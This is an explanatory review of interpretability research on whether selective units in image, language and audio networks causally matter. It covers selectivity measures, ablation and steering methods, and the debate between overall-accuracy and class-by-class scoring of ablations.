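# Individually selective units that causally control what a neural network does

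## Selective units and how their effects are tested

An artificial neural network computes its output, such as the label "bedroom" for a photograph, using a very large number of small elements called units. After training, some units respond mainly to one thing. For example, a unit may be active whenever a photograph shows a bed and nearly inactive otherwise. Does the network use such a unit to recognise bedrooms?

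A unit that responds selectively to beds does not necessarily affect the network's output. Nobody designed the unit for a purpose, and its response shows only which inputs activate it. Researchers test its effect by changing its value while the network runs and observing what happens to the output. Experiments of this kind began to accumulate around 2017 and 2018, and at first their results seemed hard to reconcile.

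### Units, activations and feature maps

A neural network is a stack of layers, each of which takes in a list of numbers and outputs another. In an image classifier, the first list holds the brightness values of the pixels. Each layer consists of units. A unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and applies a simple function to the sum, very often one that turns negative sums into zero. The result is the unit's activation. For example, if the inputs are 3 and 1, weights of 2 and −1 give a sum of 5 and an activation of 5, while weights of −2 and 1 give a sum of −5 and an activation of 0. The next layer does the same with these activations. The last layer has one unit per class, and the class whose unit has the highest activation is the network's answer. Engineers choose the number and size of the layers, and training sets the weights by repeatedly making small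 changes that reduce the errors on a collection of examples.

Many image networks are convolutional. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the image and computes the same weighted sum at every position. Each filter therefore produces a grid of activations, called a feature map or channel. If a filter responds to beds, its feature map shows roughly where the beds are. Because all the activations in a feature map come from the same weights, *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018) and *GAN Dissection* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) count the entire map as one unit. The last convolutional layer of VGG-16, the classifier studied in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020), has 512 units, each a map of 14 by 14 activations. In a language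 model, a unit is a single neuron, with a separate activation at each step of the text.

The activations of 512 units define a point in a space with 512 axes, one for each unit. A direction is a weighted combination of units, treated as one axis of that space. A single unit is the simplest case, with a weight of one on itself and zero on all the others.

There is no obvious reason why the directions that correspond to single units should be special. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) illustrated this by rotating the axes. A simpler example uses two units, one that responds to beds and one that responds to lamps. Replacing them with their sum and difference loses no information, because a later layer can recover the originals by adding and subtracting. With that correction built in, the altered network classifies every image exactly as before, yet neither of the new values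 responds to beds alone. Good performance therefore does not require selective units, so it is reasonable to ask what they do when they appear.

### Measuring selectivity

For classes, Morcos and colleagues borrowed a measure from neuroscience, the class selectivity index. Take the unit's average activation for each class (for a feature map, average over its positions first). Call the highest of these averages μ_max, and the mean over all the other classes μ_rest. Then

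selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

A unit with a mean activation of 6 for bedrooms and 2 for the other classes has an index of (6 − 2) / (6 + 2) = 0.5. The index is 0 if the unit's mean activation is the same for every class and 1 if the unit is active for only one class.

The formula ignores scale. Averages of 0.06 and 0.02 also give 0.5, so a unit that barely activates can count as highly selective. When there are many classes, the index is also poor at distinguishing a unit that responds to one class from a unit that responds to two. Suppose a unit in a scene classifier averages 6 for bedrooms, 6 for hotel rooms and 0 for the remaining 363 classes. The mean over the classes other than bedrooms is then about 0.016, and the index is above 0.99. Conversely, a unit with a little information about every class gets a low score, as Morcos and colleagues themselves note.

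Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, object that average activations hide misses and false alarms. A unit with an average activation of 6 for bedrooms might have an activation of 12 on half of the bedroom photographs and 0 on the other half. False alarms are easy to underestimate because any one class is rare. If a test set has 100 photographs for each of 365 classes, and 90 of the bedrooms but only 1% of the other photographs pass an activation threshold, that 1% is 364 photographs. About four out of five images above the threshold would then not be bedrooms, so calling the unit a "bedroom detector" would overstate its selectivity.

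Unlike a class label, which applies to the whole photograph, a concept such as a bed fills only part of it, so one can compare where the unit is active with where the bed is. Bau and colleagues did this in 2017 using intersection over union (IoU), the area that two regions share divided by the area they cover together. They enlarged the unit's feature map to the size of the image, kept only the positions where the activation was in the unit's top 0.5% over the whole dataset, and laid the result over a human-drawn outline of the concept. If the unit is active on 40 squares of a grid, the bed covers 60, and 20 squares belong to both, then together they cover 40 + 60 − 20 = 80 squares, and the IoU is 20 / 80 = 0.25. In practice, one adds up the overlaps and the combined areas over many images before dividing.

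The cut-off for calling a unit a detector was an IoU of 0.04, which sounds very low. A unit active on 100 squares, 8 of which fall on a bed covering 108, would score exactly 0.04. Scores are low partly because of how the activation threshold is set. In the 2020 work, a unit counted as active only at its top 1% of positions. If beds take up 5% of all positions, even a unit active only on beds can cover at most a fifth of the bed area, so its IoU cannot exceed 0.2. A low score can therefore come from either a fairly good match or a poor one, and the score alone is not enough to distinguish them.

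### Why a match does not settle the question

Both measures describe how a unit's activation correlates with something in an image, but they don't test how the unit affects the output. A unit that scores well on beds may have little effect on whether the network recognizes a bedroom, because later layers may give its activation weights close to zero and use other units to identify bedrooms. Or the unit may respond to pillows, and score well on beds because the two usually appear together.

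*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) criticizes IoU in particular because a good match doesn't show whether removing the unit would affect anything the network does with the concept. The same problem arises in image generators, which produce pictures instead of labelling them, even though a generator's units activate before the picture appears. A unit that is active wherever a tree is about to appear "might not actually cause that output", as Bau and colleagues put it, since other units may be responsible for the tree. Nor does a weak match show that a unit has no effect, because a unit with an IoU of 0.1 may still carry evidence that the bedroom score depends on.

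In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal ladder to describe the problem. The lowest rung concerns whether two things vary together, and the next concerns whether changing one changes the other. Without further assumptions, answering the second question requires changing one of them, no matter how much evidence there is that they vary together.

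### Changing a unit's value

The causal effect of a single unit is unusually easy to test in a neural network. A researcher can pause the computation at some layer, overwrite that unit's value while leaving every weight and every other unit in the layer unchanged, and then let the computation continue.

Ablating a unit means removing its influence by holding its output at a fixed value, often zero, whatever the input. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, remark that zero has no special meaning for a network and regard the unit's average over a dataset as slightly more principled. The choice of value can decide the outcome. For example, a unit's activation might stay close to 2.5 on every photograph. The later layers have adapted to that constant during training, so replacing it with zero may do serious damage, even though the unit carried almost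 no information about the photographs. Replacing it with the average would change almost nothing. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, distinguishes two further replacements: the unit's value on some other input (resampling) and its value on an input chosen for the purpose (patching).

Insertion means setting units to a high value at a chosen place and checking whether their concept appears there. In an image generator, the place is a patch of the feature map. Researchers set the chosen units to a constant within the patch and leave the other units' activations unchanged. They have to judge how high the constant should be. In 2020, Bau and colleagues used each unit's own top-1% level, which the unit does at least reach without intervention. Clamping means holding a unit at a chosen value throughout a computation, for example at every character a language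 model generates. Ablation is the special case of clamping to zero or to the average.

Steering is the broader term for changing an activation while the model runs in order to change its output. The simplest way to steer a single unit is to multiply its activation. A factor of 0 ablates the unit, 1 leaves it unchanged, 3 triples its activation and −1 reverses the sign. Multiplying has no effect when the activation is zero, so it can strengthen or weaken a response that the input already triggers, but creating a response requires adding to the activation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the additive form as h + αv, where h is the original activations, v is a direction and α sets the strength. If v puts all its weight on one unit, this adds an amount to that unit's activation alone.

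### Needed and sufficient

If ablating the bed unit ruins the network's recognition of bedrooms, the unit was necessary for that task. If forcing the unit on changes the label of a car-park photograph to "bedroom", the unit was sufficient to produce that label for that photograph. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that neither finding implies the other. They illustrate this with logic gates, and the same reasoning applies to the bed unit.

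Suppose the bedroom score rises only when a bed unit *and* a lamp unit are active. Ablating the bed unit on a photograph of a bedroom lowers the score, so the unit is necessary. Forcing it on for the car park, where the lamp unit is inactive, doesn't change the score. Now suppose there are two bed units, and either one is enough to raise the score. Ablating one changes nothing, because the other carries the same information, but forcing one on for the car park raises the score. Because of this redundancy, an ablation that has no effect is weak evidence that a unit is unused. One would have to ablate both bed units to see their effect.

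Barez and colleagues use "sufficient" in a stricter sense, calling a set of parts sufficient for a behaviour if the behaviour survives when one overwrites everything outside the set with reference values. A single unit is unlikely to pass that test, because even a unit selective for beds needs later layers to turn its activation into a label. Forcing a unit on while the rest of the network runs normally supports the weaker claim that the unit can bring about the effect given the rest of the network's activity.

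Ablation and steering results apply to the setting in which they were obtained. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) says that ablation suggests necessity on a distribution, meaning for the kind of input tried, and that steering suggests sufficiency in a context. Both methods can also push later layers into states that never occurred in training. A change in the output may then mean that the network has stopped working properly, and tell us little about the unit's ordinary role. Ablation also tests only whether this particular network, with its current weights, needs the unit. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) stresses that ablating units in a trained network cannot show whether it had to learn selective units in the first place. Another network might do the same job without them.

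### Average performance or one behaviour

Much of the dispute over selective units depends on what researchers measure after ablating a unit. For example, a classifier with 365 scene classes might be tested on equally many photographs of each. If ablating one unit lowers accuracy on bedrooms by 36.5 percentage points and leaves the other 364 classes unchanged, overall accuracy (the average over all classes) falls by 0.1 points, which is easy to mistake for noise. A different unit whose ablation lowers accuracy on every class by half a point looks five times as important by that score, though no class loses much. Someone who ranks units by average performance will call the first unit negligible, and someone who looks at the class accuracy drop (the accuracy lost on one class) will call it crucial, though both have measured correctly. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018),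 a review from early in the dispute, already presented the two scores side by side. Morcos and colleagues used the average score when they concluded that selectivity is a poor guide to a unit's importance, whereas the best-known experiments on tree, bed and sentiment units tracked the one thing the unit responds to.

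## Ablation scored by overall performance

The case against selective units rests mainly on experiments that Morcos and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2018. They mostly wanted to know why some networks generalize (do well on examples they never saw in training) while others only memorize. They removed units to see how heavily each kind of network relied on them, then tested whether the selective units were the important ones.

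### Selectivity and damage

They used three networks. The smallest classified the handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset and was fully connected, meaning that each unit takes input from every unit in the previous layer. (The main text describes two hidden layers, but the appendix lists four layer sizes, from 128 to 2,048 units.) Another was an 11-layer convolutional network that classified the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10 into ten classes. The largest was a 50-layer ResNet, a convolutional network with connections that skip over some layers, which classified the photographs of ImageNet into 1,000 classes.

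For each unit they computed the class selectivity index, then held the unit's output at zero and measured how far the test loss rose. The loss measures error and grows when the network gives the correct class a lower probability, so it can rise even when the damage is too slight to change any answer. They measured it over the test images of all classes together.

If selective units contributed most to performance, removing them should have raised the loss most. Morcos and colleagues tested this with Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the units' ranking by selectivity with their ranking by how much damage their removal caused. It is 1 if the two rankings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated. On MNIST the correlation was 0.095, and removing many of the highly selective units had almost no effect. On CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so removing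 more selective units tended to cause less damage. On ImageNet, removing selective feature maps was no more harmful than removing unselective ones.

A correlation of −0.428 is a fairly loose tendency. If five units, ordered from least to most selective, have damage ranks of 4, 3, 2, 5 and 1, where 5 is the most damage, the rank correlation is −0.4, yet removing the second most selective unit does the most damage. A negative correlation also doesn't mean that selective units make a network worse. That would require the loss to fall when they are removed, but the correlation is negative even if every removal raises the loss, as long as removing the selective units raises it less.

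For the two convolutional networks, Morcos and colleagues also calculated the relation between selectivity and importance separately for each layer. Early layers accounted for most of the negative correlation, and later layers showed no relation.

The selectivity index gives low scores to units that carry information about several classes, so they repeated the experiments with mutual information, which measures how much a unit's activation reduces uncertainty about the class. The two measures can disagree. With ten equally common classes, a unit that is active for exactly one has a selectivity index of 1 and carries about 0.47 bits of information about the class. A unit that is equally active for five classes and silent for the other five has an index of 0.38 but carries one bit, because knowing whether it is active halves the number of possible classes. Mutual information was also a poor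 predictor of the damage from ablating a unit, although on CIFAR-10 there seemed to be some relation in the very early and very late layers.

Morcos and colleagues compared selectivity with a simple candidate predictor of the damage from removing a filter, the sum of the absolute values of its weights. Engineers who prune networks (delete parts to make them smaller) had found that this sum tracks the effect of removing a filter. If selectivity also tracked that effect, it should rise with the sum. The two were unrelated on ImageNet and negatively correlated on CIFAR-10. This check depends on the link between weights and importance, which Morcos and colleagues took from the pruning literature. *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026) treats a version of that link, for individual weights rather than whole filters, as still needing testing.

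### Memorization and batch normalization

The rest of the 2018 work gave a reason to expect that good networks would not depend on a few special units. A network can reach nearly perfect training accuracy on randomly shuffled labels, but only by memorizing the label of each image. Memorizing should use more of the network's capacity than learning a general rule, so a randomly chosen unit is more likely to hold something the network needs.

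To test this, Morcos and colleagues ablated more and more units in random order and plotted the remaining accuracy. This cumulative ablation curve starts at the intact network's accuracy and falls to chance once every unit is gone. The faster it falls, the more the network depends on individual units. They measured accuracy on the training images because a network trained on shuffled labels has nothing to generalize. On all three datasets, the curves fell faster for networks trained on shuffled labels, although shuffling a larger fraction of the labels didn't always make the curve fall faster.

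The pattern also held when the labels weren't shuffled. In one experiment, 200 networks of identical design were trained on CIFAR-10 and differed only in their random starting weights, data order and learning rate. The five that generalized best withstood ablation better than the five that generalized worst. In another set of CIFAR-10 networks, two for each of 96 combinations of training settings, the area under the ablation curve had a rank correlation of 0.914 with test accuracy.

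These curves come from removing units at random, so by themselves they don't bear on selectivity. The link to selectivity comes from comparing networks trained with and without batch normalization, a widely used technique that improves training by rescaling each unit's activations using their mean and spread over a batch of examples. On CIFAR-10, networks with batch normalization withstood cumulative ablation much better. Their feature maps were also less selective but had higher mutual information with the class, as in the example of the unit that responds to five classes out of ten. Batch normalization thus seemed to spread information about each class over more units.

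That is suggestive, but batch normalization also changes many other things about a network, so the comparison doesn't show which change made the network robust. Isolating the effect of selectivity requires deliberately training networks to be more or less selective, which researchers did later.

### The conclusion and its limits

Morcos and colleagues concluded that class selectivity is a poor predictor of a unit's importance, and that selective units "may not be necessary for strong network performance". In their discussion, they also suggested that highly selective units may be harmful, and that methods for understanding networks by studying such units may be misleading. Morcos and Barrett (2018) stated the main result with fewer hedges in *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion*, a post for general readers. They wrote that "cat neurons", which are active only for pictures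 of cats, are no more important than "confusing" neurons with no obvious preference.

The technical version called for further work on whether selectivity helps or harms a network. It also left open whether its results, which concerned selectivity for classes, would extend to units selective for features, such as an edge at a certain angle or a texture. An experiment by Ukita, described in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory* (Amjad, Liu and Geiger, 2018), gives some reason to think they do not. It tested filters that respond to lines of one orientation. Ablating these filters in shallow layers harmed classification more than ablating unselective filters did, while ablating filters in deeper layers had little overall effect.

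The correlations also summarize the whole population of units. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* notes that ablating most units has little impact on accuracy. A rank correlation counts the order among these units just as it counts the order among the few that matter, so it can be weak even if some selective units are very important.

The choice of score matters even more, because an average over all classes can hide damage to one of them. A unit with an index of 1 is already at zero for every class but one, so holding it at zero changes nothing on 90% of the CIFAR-10 test images, or on 99.9% of ImageNet's. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) therefore scored the same kind of ablation one class at a time, and found selectivity to be a reasonably good predictor.

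Morcos and colleagues chose to set activations to zero after finding that replacing them with their average did more damage, possibly because a unit that is silent for most images is usually at zero and seldom takes its average value. Amjad and colleagues could not reproduce this difference in general. In their networks, the less damaging choice depended on the layer, the training method and the order in which they removed the units.

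### Differences between layers

Amjad and colleagues also showed how combining layers can hide a relation within each one. Suppose two units in an early layer have selectivities of 0.1 and 0.2, and removing them lowers accuracy by 5 and 6 points. Two units in a later layer have selectivities of 0.7 and 0.8, and removing them lowers accuracy by 1 and 2 points. Within each layer, removing the more selective unit does more damage, but across all four units, higher selectivity is associated with less damage. This is an example of Simpson's paradox. Both conditions for it were present in the 2018 experiments, since Morcos and colleagues found that selectivity increases with depth and that ablation does more damage in early layers.

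To look for the paradox in practice, Amjad and colleagues trained small fully connected networks on MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing pictures, and CIFAR-10, averaging over 35 to 50 copies of each. They ranked the units by mutual information and by a selectivity measure of their own, then ablated them cumulatively from the top or bottom of the ranking. When they ranked all the layers together, they confirmed the earlier finding that neither measure predicted well how much damage ablation would do. When they ranked each layer separately, removing high-scoring units generally did more damage than removing low-scoring ones. This held for networks whose units output zero when their summed input is negative. With a different activation function, or with batch normalization, the relation was weak or unclear.

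So the paradox may well explain the near-zero correlation on MNIST, because Morcos and colleagues calculated it across the whole network. It can't explain their results for the convolutional networks, where they analyzed the layers separately and still found no positive correlation. However, those networks used batch normalization, which is one of the conditions under which the relation also disappeared in Amjad and colleagues' experiments.

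To explain why selective units in early layers matter less than others, Chen, Ding and colleagues (2018) proposed in *Understanding the Importance of Single Directions via Representative Substitution* that other units can stand in for them. Starting from random noise, they adjusted an image until it activated one target unit strongly and the rest of the layer weakly. The target's representative substitution is the fraction of units in the layer that are still more active than it. If 16 of 64 units exceed the target, the value is 0.25. A value of 0 means that no other unit responds more strongly to the image.

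In a small convolutional network for CIFAR-10, selective units in the early layers had high substitution values, and the association faded with depth. In the fully connected layer just before the output, units were highly selective but their substitution values were mostly zero, so no other unit seemed able to replace them. On ImageNet, with the larger VGG-16 network, Chen and colleagues found no correlation between selectivity and substitution value. The measure is also rather indirect because it compares raw activations. A unit that is strongly active for almost any image would count as a substitute for many others, whether or not it carries the same information.

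Ablating units together is a more direct test of redundancy. Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, did this in a tiny MNIST network with 20 units in its first hidden layer. Removing unit 12 lowered overall accuracy by 44.5 percentage points and affected many digits. Removing unit 19 lowered it by 11.6 points and mainly affected the digit 1. Removing both made the network misclassify more than half of the sixes that it still classified correctly when either unit was removed alone. Amjad and colleagues saw redundancy on a larger scale in the 500-unit last hidden layer of their CIFAR-10 network. About 100 of the top-ranked units were enough for full accuracy, but the researchers had to remove roughly 250 units before the network could no longer classify.

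Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues, including Morcos, returned to ResNet-50 and ImageNet in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023). They progressively removed channels from ten separately trained networks, either starting with the most selective or in random order. In the first three of the network's four main blocks, removing the most selective channels first did less damage than random removal, as the 2018 results would suggest, but in the last block it did more. Removing selective units near the output does not always do more damage, though. In *Deleting object selective units in a fully-connected layer of deep convolutional networks* (2020), Kanda, Sasaki and colleagues found that deleting these units improved classification performance.

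Ranadive and colleagues also measured the effect during training. Average selectivity rose sharply in the first epoch (one pass through the training images), then fell within a few epochs in every block except the last. Removing selective channels did more harm at this early stage than later, clearly so in two of the first three blocks, but removing random channels was more harmful throughout. They suggest that the selective units remaining in those blocks after training are largely left over from a phase when the network used them as crude shortcuts to the answer.

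Another complication is that the selectivity index ignores how active a unit is. In *Much Easier Said Than Done*, Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022) divided the units in each layer of four ImageNet classifiers into 16 equal groups, according to how much more active they were for a chosen class than for others and how active they were in general. They ablated one group at a time and counted how many places the correct class fell in the network's ranking of answers. On average, ablating the group that was both the most selective and the most active did the most damage in all four networks, while ablating many other selective groups did little. A ranking by selectivity alone mixes units from both kinds of group, which would dilute the effect.

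The layer where ablation did the most damage depended on the class. In AlexNet, an eight-layer classifier, ablating the most selective and most active group in the third convolutional layer lowered "bookcase" by nearly 300 places. For the junco, a small bird, the most damaging group was in the layer just before the output, and no group in any layer lowered it by more than 60 places.

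## Ablation scored class by class

Later in 2018, Bolei Zhou, Yiyou Sun, David Bau and Antonio Torralba repeated the ablation experiment in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*. They removed one unit at a time and measured the accuracy lost on each class, as well as overall. They confirmed that selective units matter little to overall accuracy. But they also found that removing a single unit can badly damage a network's accuracy on a few classes, and that removing selective units tends to do the most damage of this kind.

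### Beds and waterfalls

Zhou and colleagues trained two classifiers, AlexNet and the deeper ResNet18, from scratch on ImageNet and, separately, on Places, a collection of photographs with 365 classes of scene, such as bedrooms and waterfalls. They ablated a unit by setting its weights and its bias (a constant added to its weighted sum) to zero, so that it output zero for every image. They measured accuracy on photographs not used in training, 200 per class for Places and 50 per class for ImageNet.

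Unit 115 in conv5, the last convolutional layer of the AlexNet trained on Places, responds to beds. Removing it lowered the network's overall accuracy on the test photographs only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on "youth hostel" fell by 23 percentage points, or 46 of its 200 photographs, and accuracy on "bedroom" fell by 15 points.

Another unit in the same network responds to waterfalls. Removing it lowered the score for the class "waterfall" by 50 points and also harmed "fountain" and "hot spring". In the AlexNet trained on ImageNet, removing a unit that responds to trade signs on a white background mainly harmed "ambulance", "tow truck" and "pop bottle". These classes seem unrelated until one knows what the unit responds to. Removing a unit that responds to wheels most harmed classes in which wheels are an important part of the object.

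These are hand-picked examples, so the results for whole layers matter more. For every unit in three convolutional layers of the Places network, Zhou and colleagues found the class that lost the most accuracy when that unit was removed. Removing a single unit never lowered overall accuracy by as much as one point, but more than half the units in conv5 each lowered some class's accuracy by over 10 points when removed. Taking the worst of 365 classes inflates these figures somewhat, because some class will do badly by chance, but chance would not make the damaged classes match what the units respond to. Accuracy also rose slightly on a few classes when a unit was removed, and Zhou and colleagues saw no meaningful connection between those classes and the unit.

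### What predicts the damage

To find out which units do this damage, Zhou and colleagues compared four attributes of each unit in the Places network. These were its class selectivity index, its class correlation (how closely its activation tracks the probability that the network gives to a class), its best IoU with any of 1,198 visual concepts, and the sum of the absolute values of its weights.

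Ablating more selective units tended to reduce overall accuracy less, as Morcos and colleagues had found, but it tended to cause a larger drop in accuracy on the class it harmed most. Units with a high class correlation showed the same pattern. So did units that matched a visual concept, though their link with the largest class drop was weaker. (The correlations in the paper have the opposite signs, apparently because its plots count a loss of accuracy as a negative number.) These results are compatible because a large loss on one of 365 classes hardly changes the average.

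Ablating a perfectly selective unit can affect only its own class, so the damage is bound to be somewhat concentrated. It need not be large, though, so the tendency for selective units to cause larger drops in class accuracy is an empirical finding about these networks. There are exceptions. For example, Hayne and colleagues ablated many selective groups of units with little effect.

Of the four attributes, only weight size was associated with more damage on both scores. At least for AlexNet, this supports the link between a filter's weights and its importance that Morcos and colleagues took from the pruning literature.

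Zhou and colleagues then tried to predict which class would be damaged most when they removed a given unit. They trained five copies of AlexNet on Places from different random starting weights. They fitted a simple statistical model to the conv5 units of three copies and tested it on those of the other two. The model predicted the most damaged class from a unit's scores for all classes (or all concepts). It was right for 38.08% of units when it used class selectivity, 38.28% with class correlation and 38.67% with concept matches. Averaging the three predictions gave 39.06%.

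Random guessing among 365 classes would be right 0.27% of the time, so the attributes clearly contain information about a unit's role. This holds across networks, since the model was not trained on units from the two test copies. The differences between the attributes are negligible, however. The test covered 512 units, 256 from conv5 of each AlexNet copy, and the three percentages correspond to 195, 196 and 198 correct predictions. The model was wrong for about six units in ten, although the scoring gives no credit for near misses, such as predicting "bedroom" when ablation harmed "youth hostel" slightly more.

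### Several units at once, and random directions

Removing one unit rarely destroys a network's ability to recognize a class. To see how many units a class depends on, Zhou and colleagues used a greedy procedure on conv5 of the Places network. For each class, they removed the unit whose loss lowered accuracy on that class most, then repeated the step with the remaining units. On average, removing five units lowered accuracy on the class by about 28 percentage points, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. The intact network was right about half the time, so after ten removals it recognized only about one in ten photographs of the chosen class. Removing randomly chosen units instead made almost no difference.

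Zhou and colleagues tested whether units are special, or whether erasing any direction in a layer's activity would hurt some classes and spare others. They randomly rotated the layer's axes, set one of the new coordinates to zero and rotated back.

Suppose a photograph of a bedroom gives a bed unit an activation of 6 and a lamp unit an activation of 0. Ablating the bed unit removes the whole bed signal. Erasing the difference between the two units, while keeping their sum, leaves both at 3, so half the bed signal survives. With 256 units, a random direction mixes all of them, and erasing it usually changes any one unit only slightly. If the network stored its information about bedrooms in arbitrary mixtures of units, erasing a random direction would on average harm particular classes as much as erasing a unit.

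In conv5 of AlexNet and in the last block of ResNet18, ablating units caused larger maximum drops in class accuracy than ablating random directions. It also reduced overall accuracy more, but the difference was so small that Zhou and colleagues magnified the graph's scale a thousand times to make it visible. The control shows that units are better aligned with classes than random directions are, but not that they are the best directions. Ablating a weighted combination of units chosen specifically for bedrooms might reduce accuracy on that class more than ablating the bed unit does.

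### The effect of the training method

How much a class depends on single units also varies with how the network is trained. Zhou and colleagues trained a version of AlexNet on Places with batch normalization in all five convolutional layers. It was about as accurate as the original, but its single units carried less information about particular classes. Morcos and colleagues had also measured lower selectivity in networks with batch normalization. The effect is only partial, since ResNet18 uses batch normalization by default and ablating its units still damaged particular classes more than ablating random directions did.

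Dropout had a stronger effect. This technique switches off randomly chosen parts of a network during training, so that the network cannot rely too heavily on any of them. In another version of AlexNet, Zhou and colleagues switched off half the conv5 units at random for each batch of training images. Accuracy was 2% lower. The largest class drop shrank greatly for all conv5 units, and far fewer of them matched a visual concept. In conv4, the layer before, which had no such dropout, the largest class drops grew. Some of the specialization seems to have moved to a layer where training did not penalize it.

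A network can do nearly as well without units that are crucial to particular classes, and whether such units appear depends partly on choices that engineers make for other reasons.

### Twenty units per class in VGG-16

In 2020, Bau and colleagues extended the class-by-class approach to VGG-16, a 16-layer classifier, again trained on scenes from Places. They focused on the 512 units of its last convolutional layer. The training labels covered only whole scenes, but units in this layer matched 51 kinds of object, 22 object parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. Unit 150, for example, responded to airplanes. A threshold on its activation separated airplanes from other objects with 85.6% balanced accuracy on ImageNet photographs, which were not in the network's training data.

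Balanced accuracy is the average of the percentage of photographs in a class that the network accepts and the percentage of other photographs that it rejects, so the two groups have equal weight. A network that accepts 63% of ski resorts and rejects 99.8% of other scenes scores (63 + 99.8) / 2 = 81.4%. A network that never answers "ski resort" scores 50%, because it accepts 0% of ski resorts and rejects 100% of other scenes.

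Bau and colleagues held each unit at zero in turn and ranked the units by how much this lowered the balanced accuracy for a class. For "ski resort", the four most important units responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. They then removed units in groups:

| Units removed from the last convolutional layer | Balanced accuracy on "ski resort" | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
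| The 4 most important for "ski resort" | 64.0% | |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Because the score cannot fall much below 50%, these drops look smaller than they are. If the network rejects nearly all the other scenes throughout, a fall from 81.4% to 53.5% means that the share of ski resorts it recognizes drops from about 63% to about 7%. The same ablation lowered overall accuracy by only 0.7 points.

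Bau and colleagues repeated the "ski resort" experiment for all 365 classes, with a different set of 20 units for each, and found a similar pattern on average. Removing a class's 20 most important units lowered its balanced accuracy to an average of 53.0%, while removing the other 492 lowered it by an average of only 3.6%. Choosing the units whose removal does the most damage can exaggerate their importance, because some will look important only by chance in the photographs used to choose them. For "ski resort", Bau and colleagues describe guarding against this by ranking the units on training photographs and measuring the damage on photographs the network had not seen.

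The 77.7% score with only 20 units left is easy to overstate, because balanced accuracy gives little weight to each false alarm when the class is rare. The test set had 100 ski resorts and 36,400 other scenes. A network that accepted 70 of the ski resorts and 14.6% of the other scenes would also score 77.7%, even though more than 5,000 of its "ski resort" answers would be wrong. The 20 units carry most of the information needed to tell ski resorts from other scenes, but the reduced network might still label many other scenes as ski resorts.

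Bau and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction from a test of selectivity, first finding the units that mattered to a class and then looking at what those units responded to. They counted the classes for which each unit was among the four most important. With 365 classes and 512 units, the average is 365 × 4 / 512, or just under three classes per unit. Units that were important to more classes tended to have a higher IoU with their best-matching concept. Units important to only one class or none were harder to interpret.

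This fits the weaker link that Zhou and colleagues found between concept matches and the largest class drop. A unit that detects snow well can help the network recognize several kinds of scene without being indispensable to any of them, so selectivity for a concept is different from selectivity for a class.

An experiment without ablation provides further evidence that these units matter. Bau and colleagues used an adversarial attack, which changes an image too slightly for a person to notice but enough to change the network's answer. When they altered a photograph of a ski resort so that the network called it a bedroom, activations fell in the units for snow, mountains, houses and trees. Units for beds, people's heads and sofas became more active in places where the photograph showed none of these. Across 1,000 attacked images, the units whose activations changed most were those that mattered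 most to the original and false classes. The attack can use any change that alters the answer, so it is a fairly independent check on the ranking.

### Other classifiers

Few later experiments remove one unit at a time. In *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026) did so for neurons in the second-to-last layer of ResNet-50. Removing neuron 39, which responds mainly to the eyes of cats, lowered accuracy mainly on cats and related animals. They saw a similar pattern in a vision transformer, a newer kind of image network that divides a picture into patches and relates them to one another. They present these results as a brief illustration and do not show how common such neurons are.

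Experiments on sets of units cover more classes. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (Melander, Alaoui and colleagues, 2026) covers all 1,000 ImageNet classes in ResNet-50. The researchers estimated how much each channel contributes to the score of the network's top answer, rather than which channels are active for a class, and grouped channels that tend to contribute together. For each class, they took the most closely associated group and removed either its leading channels or all the other channels in the layer. For "black widow", a spider, removing 2% of the channels greatly reduced accuracy and left other classes largely unaffected. Keeping only the selected channels produced a network that could recognize only the target class.

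Melander and colleagues also chose channels by their activations instead of their contributions, and had to remove more of them to destroy recognition of a class. A channel may be very active for black widows but have little influence on the network's answer, or even make that answer less likely. A unit's selectivity is therefore an imperfect guide to its importance for a class, even when damage is measured class by class. The method also worked less well in a vision transformer than in convolutional networks.

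*UnAct* (2026) describes a way to make a classifier forget one class by weakening the channels that are most active for it. It checks this choice of channels with a version of the selectivity index that compares the class to be forgotten with the images the network should still recognize. The chosen channels became less selective as more classes shared the same 512 channels. Their share of the forgotten class's activation was 4.38 times their share of the other images' activation with the fewest classes, and 2.54 times with the most. Removing the channels for one class is therefore more likely to affect others when many classes share a layer.

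### Emotions and music in an audio model

In *What Do Neurons Listen To?*, Kawamura, Niizumi and Ono (2026) tested sets of neurons in a transformer trained on unlabelled sound. The model has 12 layers of 3,072 neurons each. They measured how often each neuron was active for each class of sound and selected neurons whose activity was concentrated on a few classes. They then set the selected neurons to zero and tested a simple classifier on the model's output.

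In tests on recordings of actors speaking with different emotions, 22 neurons were selected for both anger and happiness. Silencing them lowered accuracy on both emotions and changed accuracy on the others only slightly. Silencing 22 random neurons had smaller effects, scattered across the classes. Anger and happiness are both high-arousal emotions, so these neurons may respond to how agitated a voice sounds rather than to either emotion specifically.

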